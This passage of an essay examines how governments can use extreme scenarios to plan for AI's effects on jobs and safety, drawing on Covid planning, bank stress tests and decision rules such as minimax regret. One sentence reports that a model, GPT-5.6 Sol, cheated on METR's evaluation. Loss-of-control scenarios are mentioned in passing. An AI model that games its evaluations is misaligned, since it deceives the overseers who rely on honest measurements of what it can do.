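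Covid-19 killed fewer people in Britain than that, so the scenario was extreme enough, but it described the wrong kind of disease. The influenza plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms could spread the coronavirus, and no stockpiled antiviral drugs worked against it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", as The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reported.

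The inquiry published its first report in July 2024. A summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, lists five flaws in how officials assessed risk. They relied too much on the single influenza scenario, and they planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. They also neglected how one failure can cause others, overlooked long-term risks to vulnerable people, and did not link their risk assessment closely enough to their plans.

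The first two flaws explain most of what was missing. Planners who take a number of deaths as given will work out how many hospital beds and mortuary places they need, but they are less likely to ask how to prevent some of those deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* singled out the lack of a system that could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, also did not adequately cover the economic and social consequences of the response. In 2020 that response included closing schools and paying millions of people not to work.

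Britain could also have planned for a severe coronavirus outbreak. South Korea expanded its testing and contact tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and used both early in 2020. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, but the 2017 public risk register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, with a worst case of about 100 deaths. Britain's only very severe disease scenario was therefore for influenza, and nobody had to plan for a severe outbreak of any other disease.

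Even a clearly labelled worst case can distract people in an emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the pandemic partly because it focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was. The scenario was meant to show what the country should be able to handle, but officials had begun to treat it as a forecast to confirm or reject.

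The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of emergency. This advice also applies to AI and jobs, because in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, office workers face either mass unemployment or deep pay cuts, depending on how quickly wages adjust. A government that prepared only for unemployment, however severe, would have plenty of staff to process benefit claims and little to offer people who still had jobs but could no longer pay their mortgages.

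There is less reason to think that British planning now covers AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues report that the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and treats AI as gradually making other risks worse, not as a possible emergency of its own.

### Fifteen scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism

Writing more scenarios does not guarantee variety. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios, and emergency planners used them to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

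If planners rank capabilities by how many scenarios require them, equipment useful only after an attack could score up to 12 out of 15. Equipment useful only in natural disasters could score at most 3, even though the United States has a damaging hurricane in most years and has rarely suffered a large terrorist attack. Each of the 12 attack scenarios may have been sensible, since an anthrax attack requires a different response from a bombing, but it was a mistake to treat the number of scenarios as a measure of importance.

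AI planners could easily repeat this. If a government commissions 15 scenarios and 12 involve an AI system escaping human control, counting the scenarios in which each policy helps will favour ways of shutting down data centres over help for displaced workers, regardless of how likely loss of control or job displacement is. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid the problem by fixing the dimensions along which scenarios may differ before they choose any. This makes a bias easier to spot but does not remove it, and they acknowledge that their own scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future better than its Slow Burn.

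### A recession every year

Bank supervisors use their extreme scenario much more precisely. Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices, share prices, interest rates and other variables. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent. Large banks report details of their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would earn and lose over nine quarters. It deducts the losses from the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

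The most important result is how far a bank's capital ratio falls, meaning its capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Normally this fall, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer", with a minimum of 2.5 percent. Suppose that a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent and its dividends amount to 0.5 percent:

Buffer: (12 − 9) + 0.5 = 3.5 percent  
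Total requirement: 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 percent

The 4.5 percent is a basic minimum for every bank, and the very largest must hold more. A bank whose ratio drops below its total requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each additional percentage point of projected losses adds $10 billion to the capital it needs.

A published rule turns the scenario into a capital requirement, so there is little room for confusion about what the scenario means. Probability still matters, because when supervisors choose 10 percent instead of 8 or 15, they are deciding how bad a recession is worth insuring against.

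It is hard to tell how well the stress tests have worked. In April 2020 US unemployment rose to almost 15 percent, well above the peak in the tests' usual scenario, and the large banks survived. But the government was supporting households and companies with trillions of dollars, so the banks never faced the losses that so much unemployment would normally cause.

Critics often say that banks learn to pass the test because the scenario changes so little from year to year. Unemployment has peaked at 10 percent in every annual scenario since 2022. Banks can learn which loans do badly in the Federal Reserve's models and replace them with loans that do better in the models but are no safer in reality. If they all make the same change, the whole banking system becomes vulnerable to whatever the models miss.

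The worst example is an earlier stress test that a regulator ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies. Both passed until shortly before the government had to take them over in September 2008. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the test's model as mortgage lending changed, and that the test assumed too small a fall in house prices. More recently, Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. It had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's test, but passing would have shown little about this risk, because interest rates fell in the scenarios of that period, as they do in most recessions.

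Banks reasonably object to frequent changes, because they cannot plan their lending if their capital requirement jumps unpredictably. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on each year's scenario in advance. That would make the supervisors more accountable and the test easier to prepare for. A sensible compromise is to keep the main scenario fairly stable and add others that do not affect capital requirements. The Federal Reserve has added such scenarios in some years since 2023. Banks have less reason to optimise for these extra scenarios, and supervisors can still learn where the weaknesses are.

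The usual recession is also a poor substitute for an AI shock, even though the unemployment rates are similar. The whole economy shrinks in the Federal Reserve's scenario, but it booms in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where mainly office workers, whom banks have long considered safe borrowers, lose their jobs. Loans to many companies might do well while mortgages in prosperous suburbs went bad, and models based on past recessions would probably misjudge both. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the UK's financial regulator to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock. Such a test would need its own assumptions about who loses their income, because changing only the unemployment rate in the usual scenario would still predict losses on the wrong loans.

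## How can an extreme scenario guide policy without being taken as the expected outcome?

The Federal Reserve uses a published rule to turn its recession scenario into capital requirements for banks, but governments preparing for AI have no such rule. They have to choose among policies that each work best in a different scenario, and how they choose determines how much weight the extreme scenario gets.

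### Three policies in three futures

Suppose that a government is considering three policies. It can do nothing, pass a law under which support for displaced workers switches on automatically when unemployment rises, or set up a large permanent programme now. These invented losses combine the harm to workers with the cost of the policy:

| Policy | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
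| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Automatic support | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Permanent programme | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each policy is the best in one scenario, so the government needs some rule for weighing the scenarios against each other. The most familiar rule is to minimise the expected loss. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

Do nothing: (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.3  
Automatic support: (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 4) = 0.61  
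Permanent programme: (0.6 × 2) + (0.3 × 1.5) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.95

Suppose officials, after reading a frightening story about AI, give the extreme scenario a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The expected losses become 8.1, 3.26 and 2.75, and the permanent programme looks best.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss in a scenario and the loss from the best policy for that scenario. Doing nothing in the extreme scenario has a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. The planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

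| Policy | Regret, modest | Regret, substantial | Regret, extreme | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Automatic support | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent programme | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Automatic support wins, and it still wins if the officials' fear of the extreme scenario grows, because their probabilities do not enter the calculation.

In this example, minimising expected loss can also lead to the best policy even when the extreme scenario's probability is greatly exaggerated. If the modest scenario stays twice as likely as the substantial one, the permanent programme becomes the best choice only when the extreme scenario's probability exceeds about 62 percent, so officials who believed it was 50 percent when it was really 10 percent would still choose correctly. A distorted probability leads to a worse choice only if it crosses a threshold at which the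 best policy changes, so planners should calculate those thresholds before they argue about the probability.

### What can go wrong with each rule

Calculating expected loss requires probabilities, and experts on AI disagree about them. The minimax rule avoids this problem by comparing only each policy's worst outcome, but it has a worse one. It favours the permanent programme here, because that policy's largest loss is 3, compared with 4 and 10 for the others. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Manski quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and complained that it can make evidence irrelevant. A doctor who followed it would never replace a familiar treatment with a new one that might conceivably be worse, however well the new one did in a trial. Similarly, a government that followed it would keep the permanent programme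 through years of low unemployment, as long as the extreme scenario remained possible.

Manski prefers minimax regret because it gives balanced consideration to every scenario and keeps the planner as close as possible to the best choice in each. But the result depends on which extreme scenarios the planner includes. Suppose the planner adds a fourth scenario, in which AI does almost all work by 2030 and doing nothing costs 40, automatic support 20 and the permanent programme 10. The maximum regret of automatic support rises from 1 to 10, while that of the permanent programme stays at 2, so the permanent programme becomes the minimax-regret choice. This would be true even if the new scenario had a one-in-a-million chance. People can therefore still sway a government that uses minimax regret by inventing more extreme scenarios, although exaggerating a scenario's probability has no effect.

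The result also depends on which policies are compared, an objection that the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954. Suppose someone proposes a ban on replacing staff with AI, with losses of 8 in the modest scenario, 5 in the substantial one and 1 in the extreme one. The ban's maximum regret is 8, which is too high for it to be the best choice. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the extreme scenario from 3 to 1, which raises the maximum regret of automatic support to 3. The permanent programme's maximum regret stays at 2, so adding the ban makes the permanent programme the best choice.

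Logic also does not settle which scenarios to include. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that the basic principles of choice mathematicians use to justify the minimax rule allow a planner to ignore a scenario if every outcome in it is worse than every outcome in the others. The extreme scenario here meets this condition, because its best result, a loss of 3, is worse than any result in the other two. Planners therefore need a standard of plausibility from outside the rule. They should set it before they see which policy it favours, then check whether leaving out the most extreme scenario changes the answer.

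### Looking for the point of failure

A government can also look for a policy that does acceptably in a wide range of futures instead of searching for the best one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for this at RAND called robust decision making. An analyst uses a computer to simulate a candidate policy in hundreds to millions of scenarios and search for those in which it does badly compared with the alternatives. The analyst works out what those scenarios have in common, changes the policy to deal with it, and repeats the test. People with different values judge the results by different measures, so they can agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast or on what matters most.

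Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They found no fixed strategy that was robust, so they chose one that set an environmental target but relaxed it if meeting it proved too expensive. Robust policies are often adaptive, because a policy that can change with the evidence does not have to suit every future from the start. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as a stress test for strategies.

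The three-policy example shows what such a test might find. Suppose the payment system breaks down in the extreme scenario, so that support arrives months late and automatic support costs 8 instead of 4. The maximum regret of automatic support rises to 5, and the permanent programme becomes the better choice. Such a breakdown is a real possibility. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that many US states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which were overwhelmed by claims in the pandemic and took months to handle emergency extensions. The government then learns from the extreme scenario that it should repair the payment system, without anyone having to say how likely the scenario is.

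The method's results depend on the quality of the model behind it. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the online tool based on the model by Korinek and colleagues leaves out policy responses, so the tool could help an analyst fill in the row for doing nothing but not the other two. Somebody also has to decide what counts as acceptable, and a lenient enough standard will make almost any policy look robust.

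### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues rely on judgement because nobody can simulate a rogue AI system the way economists simulate a labour market. They use capability-based planning, a method from defence. Planners list what a government must be able to do in a range of emergencies, then build up the capabilities that many of those emergencies require.

The paper describes 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Mass unemployment is not among them. It also lists 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater judges whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and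 side effects on three-point scales. A planner can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. For example, one rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects, while another counts only the worst scenarios in which nothing could replace it.

Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments might therefore be able to act before they agree on how much risk to accept. But the rankings agree partly because four of the five rules count any capability that is at least moderately effective. Under the fifth, which counts only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, coordination between institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing deployment led with 32 percent.

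The pilot is also very small. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and gave each capability at most two ratings. Where several scenarios fitted the same description, it chose the most severe. It left the scenarios unweighted to avoid predicting which would happen, but it acknowledges that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting.

Its most useful provisional result is that governments would need to prepare most capabilities in advance. The raters judged that 12 of the 13 could not be improvised, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 at once. The team recommends starting with two inexpensive steps: naming the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist.

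### What should trigger a response?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle with existing preparations. Defence planners already treat a war over Taiwan this way, preparing for it without first agreeing on its probability. An AI scenario is of little use if existing plans could easily handle it, however likely it is, or if no policy could affect it.

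They also recommend timing each response according to the kind of evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, if the means of delivering it already exist.

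Their advice on triggers is less consistent. They want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Yet they warn against automatic policy responses, because thresholds are hard to define and the right response depends on circumstances. They point out that AI has passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without any single milestone changing policy much. But that history also supports committing in advance to act at a threshold, because without a commitment officials can always find a reason to wait for the next one.

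Whether a policy should take effect automatically at a threshold depends on the measure and the response. An automatic trigger suits unemployment benefits, because official statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month and the government can end the extra payments if the rate falls. It suits AI abilities much less well, because METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. A government could instead commit to a formal review when a model appears to reach a threshold, and name an official who must publish a decision by a deadline.

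### Choosing signposts

A signpost is useful only if it differs between scenarios early enough for planners to act. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the share of people's tasks done by AI differs between scenarios sooner than unemployment does.

Bayes' rule shows how much sooner. Suppose that a survey can measure this share with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points, that planners start with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the survey finds exactly the value on the extreme path:

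| Survey date | Share found | Modest path | Substantial path | New probability of extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 12% |
| Start of 2028 | 7.4% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 83% |

If survey results match the extreme path exactly in early 2027, that should hardly change anyone's mind, but a match a year later should change the plan. The error of 1.5 points is hypothetical, and with a larger error it would take longer to tell whether the extreme path is happening. More accurate surveys would let planners know sooner, which is a good reason to pay for them. Anthropic proposes that AI companies and other firms report how they use AI and how it affects their workforce. Such reports would be easier to trust if someone independent checked them.

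Planners also have to compare when the warning arrives with how long a response takes. If a state needs three years to rebuild its benefit system and starts after the 2028 survey, the new system will be ready in 2031, after unemployment has reached 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario. To have the system ready by 2030, the state would have to start at the beginning of 2027, when the probability is still only about 12 percent.

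When the signposts come too late, a government can start the slow parts of a policy early and leave the expensive parts for later. For example, it can rebuild the payment system and pass a law that sets the trigger for payments, but wait to pay anyone until the trigger is reached. In the three-policy example, this costs 0.1 if AI changes little. Even if the substantial scenario were impossible, that cost would be justified as long as the extreme scenario had at least about a 1.6 percent chance.

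### Policies matched to severity

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorted nine policy ideas from outside experts, which Anthropic did not necessarily endorse, by the scenarios that would justify them. For nearly all scenarios, it listed grants to employers who train workers (perhaps $10,000 a year per trainee), tax changes that favour retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. For moderate disruption, it listed help for workers displaced by automation and taxes on computing or AI output. For severe disruption, it listed public funds that own stakes in AI companies, a national value-added tax, and a low-rate tax on business wealth.

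The company would benefit in every scenario from one item on the list, faster permits. It would lose from taxes on AI, which appear only at the moderate level and above, though it says they deserve serious study.

The proposed help for displaced workers would start at about $700 million a year. Fully compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP, almost 4,000 times as much even at the economy's present size. The proposal includes ways to expand the programme, but no office can grow that much in a few years. A small programme is useful preparation for severe disruption only if its payment system can handle many more people.

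The framework of June 2026 contains Anthropic's own proposals and ties them mainly to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow the pace of displacement |
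| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps including a basic income or a public wealth fund, with new taxes to pay for it |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic reports that it appears to pay for itself in the United States but that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), an American scheme for workers displaced by trade raised their chance of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent.

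The unemployment rate is a poor trigger if wages fall instead of employment, as in Korinek and colleagues' flexible-wage run, which would reach none of these thresholds. Anthropic tells governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well, but sets no thresholds for them. The top level is also vague, because the framework does not specify which past peak in unemployment counts. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would exceed the 1982 peak of 10.8 percent, but not the peaks of April 2020 or the 1930s.

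The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether a shock is temporary. In Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, the state pays part of the wages of staff on shorter hours, and AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid the rise in unemployment that every other G7 country had in the 2008 crisis. The scheme keeps workers with their employer until demand returns, but if AI has permanently taken over the work, the same payments keep people in jobs with no future. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some of its early measures if the demand for labour falls permanently.

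An extreme scenario can also show which policies would stop working. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare a future where AI remains a tool with others where it automates some or all essential work. If it automates everything, they expect income to go increasingly to the owners of scarce physical capital, such as chips and robots. Only policies that spread the ownership of this capital, or tax it and share the proceeds, would then reduce inequality for long. A government that funds its safety net by taxing wages should therefore know how to tax something else, even if it does not expect full automation.

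### What governments have enacted

No government appears to have enacted support that takes effect specifically when AI displaces workers. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes modernised unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use and public wealth funds as ideas under discussion in the United States in 2026.

Some older, more general measures come close. Since 1970, the United States has had a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Its triggers can respond late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Fixing those triggers would help in an ordinary recession as well as in an AI shock, which makes it one of the easiest preparations to justify. The federal government has also begun putting money into investment accounts for newborn children, though not because of AI.

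AI laws deal mostly with safety. California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on the government being able to act on the reports. Britain assessed 23 of its emergency capabilities in 2026. That process could include AI, but it still lacks a suitable set of AI scenarios.

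### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should not adopt drastic measures that only an extreme scenario would justify. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New abilities have little effect until companies build useful products and other organisations change how they work. These steps are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, so society should have time to notice problems and respond.

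They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. If they are right, planners cannot use expected loss as a guide, however large the potential loss, because the calculation would rely on a made-up probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that precautions can do harm. For example, they think that restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, one response to the fear of superhuman AI, would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. It would also make society brittle, because everyone would depend on those companies' safeguards and have little protection if the safeguards failed. A compromise between the two views of AI could therefore be worse than either, since a measure that helps in one future can increase the danger in the other.

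They recommend resilience instead, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen harm. Governments can protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts and require companies to report incidents. They can also strengthen defences at the point of attack. For example, a model asked to write an email often lacks the information to determine whether the sender is a fraudster, but a filter on the recipient's computer can check the link in the email, whoever wrote it and whichever model they used.

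Sarma and colleagues add that the harms of excessive caution are easy to overlook. Expensive rules favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions they prevent. In the three-policy example, planners tend to understate these harms in the modest column, which biases their calculations toward drastic measures even when their probabilities are right.

The labour market has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it would look almost the same at this stage of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

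### What cannot wait

The main reply is that some preparations take longer than the warning period. Sarma and colleagues write that retraining capacity, money for larger unemployment benefits, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs require years of legislation and administration. Governments would have to begin this work before they saw mass displacement. This is an objection to waiting, not to Narayanan and Kapoor's approach as a whole, because resilience has to exist before the shock. Their list of measures overlaps heavily with RAND's, which includes technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI and better monitoring.

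Investment accounts are a harder case. AI Frontiers reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want experiments to start now with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in investments, because broad ownership would take decades. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,216 in four years and $2,653 in twenty. An early start would therefore help workers a great deal if AI displaces them in the 2040s but hardly at all if it displaces them by 2030. A government that fears the fast scenario should put the payment system first.

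AI Frontiers suggests that AI may behave like earlier technologies at first and replace most labour later, which would make both camps right. Governments could then build later policies on earlier ones. But this order is also a forecast, and if AI research speeds up sharply, AI could replace most labour before the early policies are ready.

The conflict is over measures that help in one future and do harm in another, above all the release of powerful models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness because it spreads power and lets defenders use the same tools as attackers, though they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A developer who waits can still publish a model later, but no one can recall a model that people have already copied. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly before release and to delay it if the tests find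 a serious danger. It does not justify a permanent ban, because delay also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence.
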